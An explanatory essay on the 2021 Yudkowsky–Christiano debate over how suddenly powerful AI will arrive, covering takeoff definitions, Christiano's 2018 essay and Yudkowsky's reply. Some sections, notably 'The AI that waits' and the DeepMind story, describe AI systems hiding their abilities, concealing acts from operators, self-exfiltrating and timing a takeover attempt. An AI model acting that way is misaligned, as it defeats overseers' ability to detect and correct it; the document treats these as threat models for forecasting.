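# The 2021 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano on how suddenly powerful AI will arrive

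## What the two sides disagreed about and how the conversations came to be held

In the autumn of 2021 a small group of researchers argued, mostly on a chat server, about how suddenly artificial intelligence would become powerful. The main participants were Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, and Paul Christiano, a younger researcher who shared much of his concern. Both thought that machines would eventually surpass people at nearly everything, and that this could go very badly. Christiano expected years of warning, during which AI would visibly reshape the economy and each system would improve somewhat on the last. Yudkowsky thought the world might look fairly ordinary until shortly before a catastrophe.

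### The vocabulary

Most of the terms used in the debate predate it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and reason across as wide a range of subjects as a person can. Alignment is the problem of getting such a machine to pursue the goals its makers intend. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being roughly as useful as a person to being far more useful.

In 2018 Christiano defined a takeoff as slow, or soft, if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast, or hard, takeoff, AI goes from modest to overwhelming impact without that build-up. Even a "slow" takeoff would mean faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Output now takes around 25 years to double, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's plain-language summary of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI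 Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

An AI that could do the work people now do to build AI could build a better AI, which would be even better at that work, and each gain would make the next one easier to find. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. The speakers use "foom" to mean the loop running very fast. The word imitates the sound of something going up all at once, and they also use it as a verb, as in "an AI fooms".

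A precursor is an earlier, weaker system that shares most of a later system's technology, as DeepMind's first AlphaFold program did with AlphaFold 2. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued at length over whether a precursor should also be expected to have much of the later system's effect on the world.

The "core of generality" is Yudkowsky's own phrase and the least settled of these terms. Evolution selected human brains for tasks like chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains can design nuclear plants. Yudkowsky inferred that some mechanism lets a mind work across very many domains at once, and that an AI project could stumble on it too. He did not say what the mechanism is. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), their first conversation, Christiano called the models of AI progress that Yudkowsky built on such ideas "bonkers" and offered to bet against them.

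### The earlier argument with Hanson

Yudkowsky had argued about much of this in 2008 with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog they then shared. In Alexander's retelling, Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing many things over decades or centuries and no single moment at which it happened. He also expected the first human-like machines to be uploaded copies of human brains. Yudkowsky held that once researchers had human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would carry it to superintelligence in anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one started counting. The two also disagreed about generality. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that Hanson had thought AI would need training in many separate domains, with little carrying over between them. Yudkowsky's answer was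 that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and design cars anyway. He believed that events had since gone even further in his direction than he had predicted, because OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was both simpler and more general than he had argued such systems would be. This assessment is Yudkowsky's own, and it matters for the 2021 debate because he kept hearing Hanson's views in what Christiano wrote.

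Yudkowsky's 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" found that the usual historical comparisons supported contradictory conclusions. It proposed to reason about the mechanism instead, by asking how much additional intelligence a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to improve minds. Observations such as the evolution of humans would then put bounds on the answer. One passage that Alexander quotes considers Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, here put at every year and a half. Minds running a million times as fast as ours would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and through all the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in 20.9 hours. If thinking were the only input, their next generation of chips would take about 47 seconds. Chips also require factories, and Alexander allows that other inputs would become the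 bottleneck. The argument does show that a trend produced by human engineers at human speed is a poor guide to what happens once the engineers change. Yudkowsky did not entirely give up analogies afterwards, and Alexander complains, with some justice, that he still compares chimps and humans too often.

### The people, and the AI they had in front of them

Hanson took no part in the 2021 debate. Christiano had taken over the gradualist case with his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", which is based on the idea that a slightly weaker AI will come before any incredibly powerful one. He was a gradualist only in relative terms, since he told Alexander that he still saw about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff.

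The series page *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* gives the speakers' affiliations. Yudkowsky was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he had helped found in 2000. Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center, which he had set up in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and had written a report that forecast when AGI would arrive by comparing the computation used in AI training with that in brains and evolution. Carl Shulman was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Rob Bensinger of MIRI, among others, joined for parts of the conversations.

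Christiano, Cotra and Shulman mostly argued on the same side, but their opinions were not fully independent. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Yudkowsky asked how far they had reached their opinions separately, and Cotra joked that Shulman was "the source of all opinions" at Open Philanthropy. Shulman said that he had worked out his points about brain evolution by himself long before, and that Christiano had heard them but had also come up with some of them independently. The three also held different positions. Shulman thought that broadly human-level AGI would lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year, which sounds much like Yudkowsky's view, but he expected weaker systems to produce a great deal of economic value first.

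When the conversations took place, ChatGPT was still more than a year away. GPT-3, from 2020, had been trained on a very large scale to predict the next piece of text, and could write passable prose on most subjects. Codex, a related model that OpenAI had trained on computer code, had come out in summer 2021. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, had startled biologists at a contest in late 2020. Christiano estimated that the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research and development.

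The two men judged these systems somewhat differently. Yudkowsky thought Codex had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level, though he had not tried it. Christiano considered it a much better demonstration than anything before it, but still not useful. Yudkowsky thought AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding protein shapes, while Christiano had no idea what it was good for and guessed that its value was small. They were closer on GPT-3. Yudkowsky thought it had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", wider than a chimpanzee's in some respects but less deep, and Christiano called it "really dumb". When they discussed it with Cotra on 21 September, all three agreed that GPT-3 would not foom, and Yudkowsky doubted that even a billion-fold increase in its thinking time would change that.

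### How the conversations came about

The takeoff debate grew out of a discussion about how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky began that discussion with Richard Ngo on 5 September on Discord, a chat service where MIRI had opened several channels. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. Ngo, who was at OpenAI by the time the logs appeared, asked Yudkowsky to respond to the essay "Takeoff Speeds". At 16:52 on 14 September Yudkowsky wrote that he might try "liveblogging" it, and he worked through it section by section until after 21:30. Christiano joined at 22:15. He began by saying that Yudkowsky's views, so far as they predicted anything about 2015 to 2020, had been "much more wrong than right", and he offered bets on 2025. The two continued until a quarter past midnight.

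Five more conversations followed in the next ten weeks.

| Talk (2021) | Main speakers | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–15 September | Yudkowsky, Christiano | Yudkowsky's comments on "Takeoff Speeds", then a live debate | 22 November 2021 |
| 20–21 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Chess and Go programs, what foom requires, brain size | 25 November 2021 |
| 21–22 September | Shulman, Yudkowsky | Extrapolating trends, AI's effect on the economy | 4 December 2021 |
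| 22–24 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Why early prototypes should have little impact, concrete predictions | By 31 December 2021 |
| 23 September – 2 October | A larger group | Rules of thumb for forecasting technology | By 31 December 2021 |
| 19 October – 27 November | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Near-term AI predictions, the evolution of human intelligence | By 28 February 2022 |

The dates of the conversations come from MIRI's index of the whole series, which also includes conversations on alignment. MIRI posted the "Takeoff Speeds" log on its blog on 22 November, the log with Cotra three days later, and Shulman's on 4 December. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) lists the next two logs as already published, and the *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the last.

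Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky began a later conversation on 22 September, which Bensinger opened with a new question. He imagined an algorithm, unlike current ones, that could reason about science as well as a person without needing vast computing power. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, so he asked why a rule of thumb like "innovations are almost always low-impact" should be evidence about it. By the autumn the speakers were also watching the news for evidence. When Christiano and Yudkowsky resumed on 19 October, Yudkowsky began with what he called "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". Two weeks later he cited a result from EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games, which he said would, if true, falsify Christiano's view of current AI.

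MIRI describes the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". Bensinger edited and posted them, on one site under the title *2021 MIRI Conversations*. According to the introduction to the first log, the editors corrected typos and a few confusing sentences, moved some messages closer to the ones they answered, merged some channels, and removed nothing of substance except the names of people who preferred not to be cited. The speakers added a few comments in November. Because the messages were left mostly as typed, many of the numbers are quick guesses. Within one day, for example, Christiano's estimate of how far DeepMind's Go program AlphaZero had run ahead of the trend rose from about five years to about ten.

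In a note attached to the first log, Yudkowsky asked people not to summarise him with phrases like "the key point is", because he fits his arguments to whatever the other person doubts. The request is fair, but tailoring his arguments this way makes his own reasons harder for readers to identify. An answer he gave Christiano in September 2021 may not be why he holds the view himself.

### The disagreement

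Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed mainly about what would come just before AI's last stretch of rapid self-improvement. They differed less about how long that stretch might take. Cotra pointed out on 21 September that Yudkowsky allowed for anything between two hours and a couple of years, and the upper end was roughly what Christiano believed. Christiano also told Yudkowsky that misaligned AI was "unprecedentedly scary" for a reason that had almost nothing to do with how fast takeoff went. Both expected an AI that would need two years to foom by improving itself to arrive before one that would need two hours. Christiano thought it would arrive years earlier, when AI was already a very big business, because he expected the time an AI needs to foom to fall along a smooth curve, perhaps halving each year. At that rate the two AIs would arrive about thirteen years apart, and the slower one would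 finish long before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky, who expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead", saw no reason to expect such a curve. He thought an AI below some threshold would never foom, however long it ran, while one a little above it might foom very quickly. The two-year AI might therefore come only months or days before the two-hour one, with no sign of the difference in the world's economic statistics.

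## Christiano's 2018 essay: slightly weaker AI comes first

Christiano published his reasons for expecting a smooth curve more than three years before the chats, in a post on his blog, The Sideways View, on 24 February 2018. Futurists had long argued over whether AGI would come from one small group's breakthrough or from a steady acceleration shared among many, and he argued for the acceleration. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) opens with a short positive argument, then goes through nine reasons for expecting a fast takeoff, nearly all headed by a one-sentence summary of his reply.

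### Why slow means sooner

In what Christiano called a slow takeoff, "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner", though the name suggests almost the opposite. If superintelligence arrives on the same date either way, the five years before it are fairly ordinary in a fast takeoff, whereas in a slow one weaker AI has already transformed the economy.

The comparison holds only relative to that date. In calendar time, someone who expects a fast takeoff in five years expects AI to change the world earlier than someone who expects a slow takeoff over the next thirty years.

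Christiano described the fast scenario as growth that accelerates from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years, at 30% in a little over two and a half years, and at 3,000% in under eleven weeks. He expected the economy to stay in the middle of that range long enough for everyone to notice. The blog post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his guess that "merely very powerful" AI would produce something like 50% growth before incredibly powerful AI produced 100%, and that years would separate the two, rather than months or decades. People can check this view with his test of whether a four-year doubling of output comes before a one-year doubling. He so expected people to first face incredibly powerful AI in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening".

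### The argument in steps

The positive argument is short enough to number.

1. For most things, it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version than how to make the thing itself.
2. Someone will therefore build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one.
3. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world. Growth would be almost as fast, and military capabilities almost as great, as with the incredibly intelligent one.
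4. The incredibly intelligent AI therefore arrives in a world that weaker AI has already changed, and the last step is not the first big one.

The same reasoning applies to the slightly worse AI, which should have had a slightly worse forerunner, and so on backwards. This repetition turns a single step into a ramp, whose steepness depends heavily on what "almost" means. Suppose a new generation of AI appears every six months and each has 90% of the impact of the next. Five years before the final system, AI would already have about 35% of its impact, which would be obvious. If each generation has only 10% of the impact of the next, AI would have just 1% of the final system's impact one year before it arrives. Both cases fit the claim that something weaker came first. Christiano's guess that years would separate 50% growth from 100% growth assumes that the true ratio is high.

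The numbered version leaves several premises unstated. "Easier" implies "earlier" only if many people are trying. A single laboratory with no rivals could skip the weaker version, or build it and never release it. Christiano accepted that his view depended on this. In his first conversation with Yudkowsky, in September 2021, he said that things nobody has spent much on are easier to improve, and that it was "a separate prediction" of his view that people would spend enormous sums on every relevant technology. He imagined so much investment that skilled people would be scarcer than money. If that prediction failed, a small team could still leap ahead of everyone. The definition of a crowded field is also flexible. At the time of the Wright brothers, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on flight if one includes balloons and airships. A defender of the essay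 could choose whichever definition fit the outcome.

For the argument to hold, someone with money must also notice that the weaker system would be profitable, and must notice this early enough to build it before the stronger one arrives.

The premise most open to attack is that a slightly less capable AI would be only slightly less useful. A precursor with nearly all the abilities of world-changing AI could have almost none of its effect, just as a key that is almost the right shape doesn't open the lock. Christiano regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule. He said he would be fairly persuaded of a fast takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as the arguments for a jump had been for nuclear weapons, but he had not found any that were.

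Even if we grant all of these premises, the numbered argument supports a continuous takeoff more directly than a slow one. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes the two, describing a usage in which a takeoff is continuous if capability rises without sudden jumps, as one component technology after another is invented, improves and levels off, even if the whole process is short. The claim that "slightly worse AI comes first" does not establish how long the process lasts.

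### A missing ingredient

Two of the nine arguments for fast takeoff later took up much of the debate. One was the gap between chimpanzees and humans, and Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness. The other was self-improvement, and he replied that AI that was mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that was great at it.

A third possibility is that AGI depends on a key insight, or "secret sauce". Systems without it would stay weak however much money went into them, and the first system with it would be overwhelmingly strong. Christiano thought this pattern was uncommon in the history of technology and saw no reason to expect it more from AGI than from other inventions. He thought the closest comparison was earlier applications of AI, which had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked people who disagreed to name their best historical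 examples, so that both sides could argue about the same cases.

Christiano's reply relies on base rates, so it can show that a missing insight is unlikely but cannot rule one out. *Foom and doom 1*, a 2025 defence of the idea that a small group might suddenly build a "brain in a box in a basement", addresses a closely related objection, that if a much more powerful approach to AI existed, somebody would already have found it. The essay grants that sudden breakthroughs are rather rare where the potential profits are extreme and the invention could have come many years earlier. It offers a few exceptions, among them wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which show that a simple and profitable idea can go unnoticed for a long time. But these exceptions weaken Christiano's argument less than the concession supports it, because his argument is about fields that attract a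 lot of money and talent, and better suitcases never attracted anything like as much of either as AI has.

According to the argument from universality, some minds may be able to learn anything, given enough time, while others hit a ceiling, so AI could take off suddenly when it crosses that threshold. Christiano thought that if universality is extremely helpful, designers will want it early and will accept higher cost or lower speed to get it, because they try to make every system as useful as they can. The first universal systems would then be slow, expensive and not very impressive, and would improve from there. He therefore rejected the picture of today's AI as a handicapped human whose handicap shrinks each year until it reaches zero and the machine takes off.

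This works if designers can get universality by giving up something else, such as speed, but not if it requires an idea that nobody has had. Christiano acknowledged that this led back to the question of a secret sauce, which he had just called unlikely. He also believed that researchers could already, in 2018, have made universal AIs that would learn on their own and eventually reach any level of capability. He thought they hadn't bothered because universality was not important to performance and the systems would be "really slow". He gave no argument for this, saying that it was too complicated for the essay and that his case did not rest on it. Without one, the claim should carry little weight with anyone who does not already share his technical judgement.

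Christiano was least sure what to make of the argument that understanding "clicks". According to this argument, everything is entangled with everything else, so a mind might go quite abruptly from understanding very little to understanding basically everything. Christiano wrote that he did not yet understand the argument and was unsure whether it had any merit. But the version he could state seemed wrong to him. He thought that information is not that entangled, and that a generalist AI's understanding of each subject will improve continuously.

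### Getting AI into use

Companies take years to fit a new AI system into their work. A sufficiently capable system might fit itself in, much as a new employee learns a job by asking questions. If the delay falls from years to days at about the time AGI appears, the effects of AI could arrive all at once even though the technology had improved steadily. Christiano replied that AI with intermediate deployment times will come between AI that is slow to deploy and AI that is fast to deploy.

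Slightly weaker AI probably will come first, but that does not quite settle how suddenly powerful AI will affect the economy. Imagine a system that takes five years to spread through the economy, and a better one, built two years later, that takes one year. The better system is in full use by year three, when its predecessor is little more than halfway through its rollout. Each generation reaches full use before the next only if the delay between building a system and fully adopting it shrinks by less than a year for every year that passes. If the delay shrinks faster, the later system overtakes the earlier one, and the intermediate stage hardly shows in the economic figures. Whether it will shrink that fast is an empirical question.

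Removing the last human from a process raises a similar worry. Suppose that machines do their share of a job in one minute and a person then spends an hour on the rest. Making the machines faster saves almost no time, but replacing the person with another minute of machine time cuts the job from sixty-one minutes to two, a thirtyfold gain from what looks like a small final improvement. Christiano expected that by the time people left a process altogether they would have been "modestly improving output rather than acting as a sharp bottleneck". Presumably this is because a firm will drop the person as soon as the time saved is worth more than the quality lost, which should happen well before the machine matches the person at that part of the job. The process then goes through an early version with somewhat worse output instead of making a sudden jump.

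This holds only if firms are free to make the trade and the machine can do the last part at least badly. A law that requires a human signature, or a task the machine can't do at all, would keep the bottleneck in place to the end. Christiano later became less dismissive. In a comment under the blog post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he allowed that full automation might bring big advantages, and that there were plausible arguments that people and AI would therefore add little to each other's work. He still thought it clear that they would add something.

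### Half the money, six months earlier

The two remaining arguments both concern money. One is that AGI may emerge as a side effect of other work, in which case nobody would have invested in building a weaker version. Christiano instead expected people to see AGI coming and invest heavily.

The other, headed "Train vs. test", starts from the fact that a machine-learning system is useless when its training begins and may be very good when it ends, perhaps only weeks later. If the first AGI comes out of such a run, the world could seem to go from no AGI to AGI within weeks. Christiano thought the finished system should instead be compared with the best one that anybody could have trained somewhat earlier. Because training is expensive, that comparison depends on investors' decisions.

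Christiano argued that if you can raise $X to train an AGI capable of taking over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone else to raise half as much six months earlier and train an AGI that could "merely radically transform the world", because they would have had six months of "absurd profits". He also made a military version of the argument. If your AGI would let you dominate everyone else, a rival could have spent less, earlier, on a system that gave them a large military advantage, and used it to take what you had.

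Invented figures show how strong the incentive is. Suppose X is $10 billion, so the earlier group spends $5 billion. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year. If the group's system lets it capture just 1% of that for six months, it takes in $500 billion, a hundred times what it spent on training. Leaving aside the cost of running the system, the investment is profitable on average if its chance of success is better than one in a hundred, so pessimism about profits is a weak objection.

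The conditions on the technology are more demanding. The earlier group has half the money and older methods. If methods become twice as efficient every year, a dollar spent six months earlier buys about 71% as much effective training, so half the money buys about 35% as much. The argument therefore assumes that a system with about a third of the effective training could still transform the world. This is quite plausible if abilities grow gradually with scale. It is false if a threshold of the kind described above lies anywhere within that threefold range, because the earlier group would then have spent $5 billion on an ordinary system. So the example shows what competition would do if there were no thresholds, and can't be used as independent evidence against them.

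The group must also be able to sell the system's work within six months, which depends on customers, regulators and how long deployment takes. It has to control the system well enough to profit from it. The group's backers must also believe, before the system exists, that it has at least that one in a hundred chance. Investors who regard world-transforming AI as science fiction will turn down even a very good bet.

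One round of the argument gives only six months of warning. Getting years of warning requires repeating it for the group that spent $5 billion, whose predecessor could have spent $2.5 billion, and so on. Three years before the final system, the sum is about $156 million, and it must still buy a system that earns a large profit. The argument stops working once a weaker system is no longer worth the money. If that point is three or four years before the final system, the result is something like Christiano's slow takeoff, but if it comes after one or two rounds, there is at most a year of warning.

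### How sure Christiano was

Near the end of the essay, Christiano considered whether the arguments for fast takeoff might be convincing together even if none was convincing alone. He rejected this, arguing that each was "perfectly consistent" with steadily accelerating growth and so did not undermine it. That does not follow, because an observation can be consistent with a theory and still count against it if the rival theory makes the observation more likely. Several weak arguments can also add up to a substantial probability. Nine independent arguments that each had only a 4% chance of establishing a fast takeoff would together give it about a 31% chance. The total for the essay's arguments would be lower because they are not independent, since the one from universality largely reduces to the one from a missing insight.

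Christiano later recalled, in a comment under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, that he gave fast takeoff a 30% probability when he wrote the essay. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports a similar figure, about one in three, for 2022. Some of the 30% seems to have come from doubt about whether he had understood the other side. When he shared the essay, he said he suspected that his list was missing the main intuitions behind fast takeoff, or that he had not articulated them correctly.

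In the same comment he raised the figure to between 40% and 50%. He had become less sure of his definition, but he was also more confident that Yudkowsky was wrong. Almost all of the probability was now on worlds where the economy only just fails the four-year test. He had earlier put 10 to 20% on the crazier kind of world that Yudkowsky imagined, but his probability for much more abrupt scenarios, such as the "teleportation" that Bensinger had discussed, had kept falling and was now below 10%.

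Christiano gave reasons to expect a slower takeoff and reasons to expect a faster one. People and AI systems will probably produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone, which spreads the gains over a longer period. AI progress also requires computers and large experiments, and their supply cannot grow as fast as the supply of AI labour. Investment had been multiplying, but its growth might have to slow by the time it reached tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Takeoff could be faster because developers might put half of all AI labour into AI research, a field with few human workers. AI would then start to speed up its own development once it matched the output of millions of people, long before it matched that of billions. Christiano thought the biggest question was probably how much revenue general AI would earn before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens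 of trillions of dollars, he considered a slow takeoff, by his own definition, very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff counted as slow would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investments in AI.

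## Yudkowsky's line-by-line reply of 14 September 2021

Yudkowsky quoted the essay a sentence or two at a time and typed his reactions under its headings. His comments make up the first part of Yudkowsky and Christiano. Many of them concern the claim that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would change the world almost as much. Yudkowsky called this step in the argument "a massively invalid reasoning step". He granted that a slightly worse AI would come first. He wrote that however fast the takeoff, people would be able to look back, "nod wisely" and point to earlier systems that had foreshadowed the final one, and that GPT-3 might already be one of them. But he saw no reason why such a forerunner should have had much effect on the world.

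### 95% of the technology

Yudkowsky thought Christiano kept inviting readers of the essay to assume that a precursor with 95% of the technology would have at least 10% of the impact. He asked where he could find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also asked for a cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin, used all but one of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He had trouble thinking of any clear case where the pattern held.

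The Amazon question is weaker than it looks. A company whose ideas are nearly as good as Amazon's may get very little business because customers go to the market leader, whereas Christiano's slightly worse AI would have the market to itself until the better one arrived. The Bitcoin question avoids this problem because it is about a forerunner.

Technology first gives a system some ability, and that ability then changes something outside the system. Yudkowsky thought that progress could stop being smooth at either stage, or through feedback when an AI works on AI.

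On the step from technology to ability, Yudkowsky wrote that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights behind a later one does not necessarily have 95% of its intelligence. How much it has depends on how the insights combine. If each contributes an equal share, the earlier system does have 95%. If each insight doubles what the others achieve together, it has half. If the system can't run at all without the missing insight, it has nothing. His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion-level program for the board game Go. He thought little of its technology was new, if basics like matrix multiplication count toward the total, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. The percentage also means little because anyone who counts such basics as insights can push the shared fraction as close to 100% as they like.

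Greater ability may also have no effect until it reaches some threshold. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if regulators then take years. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a third-tier journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the rate of progress is the same. People can also hold back an ability they already have. Yudkowsky imagined a laboratory whose AI can design molecular factories, but not ones good enough to save the world. The laboratory holds off on demonstrating them because that would only attract unwelcome attention.

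Yudkowsky illustrated what feedback could do with a story in which DeepMind uses an AI internally to help build smaller AIs. DeepMind then applies the next generation to itself, and the result is substantially better at building AIs. The excited researchers give it ten times as much computing time, and it builds something deeply general. This new system works out that it should hide its abilities from people, copies itself elsewhere on the internet, steals computing power and goes on to superintelligence. Christiano had already argued in the essay that AI that was mediocre at self-improvement would come first. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny difference separates a reaction that dies out from one that runs away.

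Yudkowsky warned readers not to assume that his worldview depended on this story. He offered it as one of several "non-ruled-out models" in which the precursor exists but the early impact does not. Such models show that the precursor doesn't guarantee the impact. But Christiano had argued only that the impact was likely, so the models weaken his argument only to the extent that they are probable, and Yudkowsky did not say how probable he thought they were.

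### The AI that waits

The best of his counterexamples concerns an AI that wants to do something its operators would stop. Yudkowsky wrote that before any AI can act while hiding everything from its programmers, there will be one, "albeit perhaps only 2 hours earlier", that can hide 95% of the meaning of its acts. The earlier AI does nothing because it doesn't want to get caught, while the later one acts because it is very certain of hiding everything.

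Suppose, using invented numbers, that the plan takes 100 separate acts, each equally likely to be noticed, and that the operators shut the AI down if they notice even one. Suppose also that success is worth 1 to the AI, a shutdown 0, and waiting for a better opportunity 0.9. The AI should then act only if its chance of hiding all 100 acts is above 90%.

| Chance of hiding one act | Chance of hiding all 100 | What the AI does |
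|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | Waits |
| 99% | 37% | Waits |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | Acts |
| 99.99% | 99% | Acts |

The AI's chance of complete success rises continuously with its skill, although most of the rise comes in the last percentage point. Its behaviour isn't continuous, because it must either carry out the plan or not. Acting becomes better than waiting when the AI has about a 99.89% chance of concealing each act. Someone who counted only attempted takeovers would see none while the AI's skill improved, and then a complete attempt.

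Yudkowsky did not expect the earlier stages to give much warning either. He expected that some lesser AI would partly understand its situation and avoid doing things its operators would consider bad. He thought the operators would most likely be pleased with it.

In Alexander's version of the argument, the AI also hides its intelligence. Its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it believes it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best strategy is to wait a year while pretending to be less capable than it is. Economic growth during that year would be lower than one would expect from the AI's real abilities.

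The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on how much waiting is worth to the AI. If the AI expects its operators to replace it in six months with a successor that has different goals, waiting might be worth only 0.05. It would then act once it could hide about 97% of its acts, and it would fail 19 times out of 20, probably in full view. An AI that overestimated its own skill would also give itself away. And if many AIs exist, with different plans and levels of patience, the failed attempts should start early and gradually become more competent. So the sudden jump requires a patient AI that judges its own abilities well, and few impatient AIs alongside it.

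The example is also more relevant to rebellion than to the economy. An AI that is waiting to rebel can do profitable work in the meantime, and it has good reason to, since people keep useful systems running. The world could therefore have a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition and still face a sudden revolt at the end of it. To prevent the economic build-up, the AI would have to hide its usefulness too, as Alexander's does, and developers who choose the most useful systems would presumably tend to discard AIs that hide it well.

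### Who has to prove what

Yudkowsky objected to the way Christiano argued as much as to any one step in the essay. He called it "one very long filibuster" on the theme that smooth outputs are the default. In his view, Christiano showed that each argument for fast takeoff might be wrong, then returned every time to a default he had never defended. Yudkowsky asked what readers would make of a "mirror-universe essay" that assumed fast takeoff and criticized the arguments for a slow one. By the end he was no longer trying to be diplomatic, and wrote that he was "tired" and had "lost a lot of hope."

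The complaint is partly right. Christiano did give a positive argument, that slightly worse versions of a technology are easier to make and almost as good. But he spent much less of the essay on it than on replying to the other side, and he did not go through a list of technologies to show that it usually holds. Many of his replies show only that a given consideration need not lead to a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky was right that refuting nine arguments for a conclusion is not evidence for its opposite unless one already has reason to believe the opposite.

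Christiano did have a reason for treating smooth progress as the default, though he mostly left it to others to set out. He pointed readers to *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies to forecast AI. The group says that no argument it has seen justifies putting the chance of a large jump in AI above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", though it considers the question open. This is a real argument, and people can check it against history. However, the group measures a jump by how many years of past progress on some metric it equals. A low rate of such jumps is evidence that measured performance improves smoothly as technology advances, but it is much weaker evidence about how performance turns into effects on the world.

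Christiano had also asked his opponents for historical examples, which counts against the charge that he wanted to protect the default from evidence. Yudkowsky now gave some, including the evolution of humans, fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aircraft and AlphaFold 2.

Alexander defended the default with an analogy. Someone who has walked a thousand miles across a gently sloping plateau needs more evidence to believe in a huge cliff just out of view than to believe that the slope continues. He thought this would be true even if they had passed three cliffs on the way. He is clearly right about the next mile, since three cliffs in a thousand miles suggest a chance of about 0.3%. But the debate was about whether there is a cliff anywhere between present AI and superintelligence. If that distance is 300 miles, the same rate gives about a 59% chance of at least one. Alexander's cliff was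 to be bigger than any before it, which makes it less likely, but how much less depends on how cliffs vary in size. The strength of the default therefore depends on how far one thinks AI still has to go.

Each side also thought the other was making the more specific prediction. Yudkowsky said that Christiano was "asking for a specific miracle", in which an AI is general enough to double the world economy in four years but not to build its own successor, and nobody else builds a better AI in the meantime. He complained that nobody on the slow side ever described such an AI. Alexander replied that Yudkowsky needed AI that helps a little, then a long gap in which better technology brings no further returns, and then superintelligence. Both descriptions have some force, since Christiano's scenario has to last for years and Yudkowsky's needs a gap in a particular place. Neither man was entitled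 to treat his own scenario as the default.

### What the earlier systems could do

When Christiano joined the chat that evening, he and Yudkowsky took over an hour to establish what he was claiming. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view required only that AI be able to write a simple computer game and predict protein shapes before AI could foom. AI could already do both, so on that reading a sudden foom could follow. Christiano said no. Yudkowsky later explained that he was having difficulty because the early events in Christiano's forecast could come true in many ways without leading to the later ones.

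At 23:38 Yudkowsky tried again. He thought the AI that ends the world might have had no earlier prototype that shared 90% of its technology and earned a trillion dollars, and he asked whether Christiano's view ruled this out. Christiano answered that he had no strong view about "containing 90% of the technology". His main claim was that earlier systems would already have been able to do "practically the same thing" as the one that ends the world. He argued that if an AI can foom in a day, one that needed a month must have existed years before and would have foomed first.

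This restatement answers much of the 95% objection. A system with 19 of 20 insights may be useless, but Christiano isn't counting insights. In his essay he had written of a slightly worse AI, which already describes performance, so Yudkowsky's percentage was never a very good paraphrase. Yudkowsky also mentioned e-gold, an earlier kind of digital money, and under the restated claim it might count as a forerunner of Bitcoin however little technology the two shared. He brought it up for a different reason, to point out that e-gold was already illegal and that a version 10% better would have been no use.

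The restatement does less to address the other gaps. It gives no new reason to believe that ability grows smoothly, so anyone who thinks a single insight can produce a large jump in performance will still reject that claim. It also doesn't address concealment. The AI that could hide 95% of its acts can do practically the same things as the later one that could hide them all, but only the later one acts. The same problem affects Christiano's own example. A foom that lasts a month gives people thirty times as long to notice as one that lasts a day, so an AI that feared detection might not start the slower one even if it could.

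Christiano also answered with a test. If the world can end "out of nowhere", he said, products worth $100 billion a year should also appear out of nowhere, because whatever lets one prototype leap from nothing to overwhelming power should sometimes let another leap from nothing to enormous commercial value. People would survive the commercial leaps and could observe them.

In the chat he said that research worth much more than it cost would surprise him, though a tenfold return would not if the case had been picked for having worked well. In a comment under Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) he wrote that he would not be very surprised if people spent $1 billion a year on a technology and its profits then went from nothing to $1 billion a year. For him, "the crazy part" would be spending $1 billion and then bringing in $100 billion a year. He expected investors to compete for such returns until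 they were no longer available.

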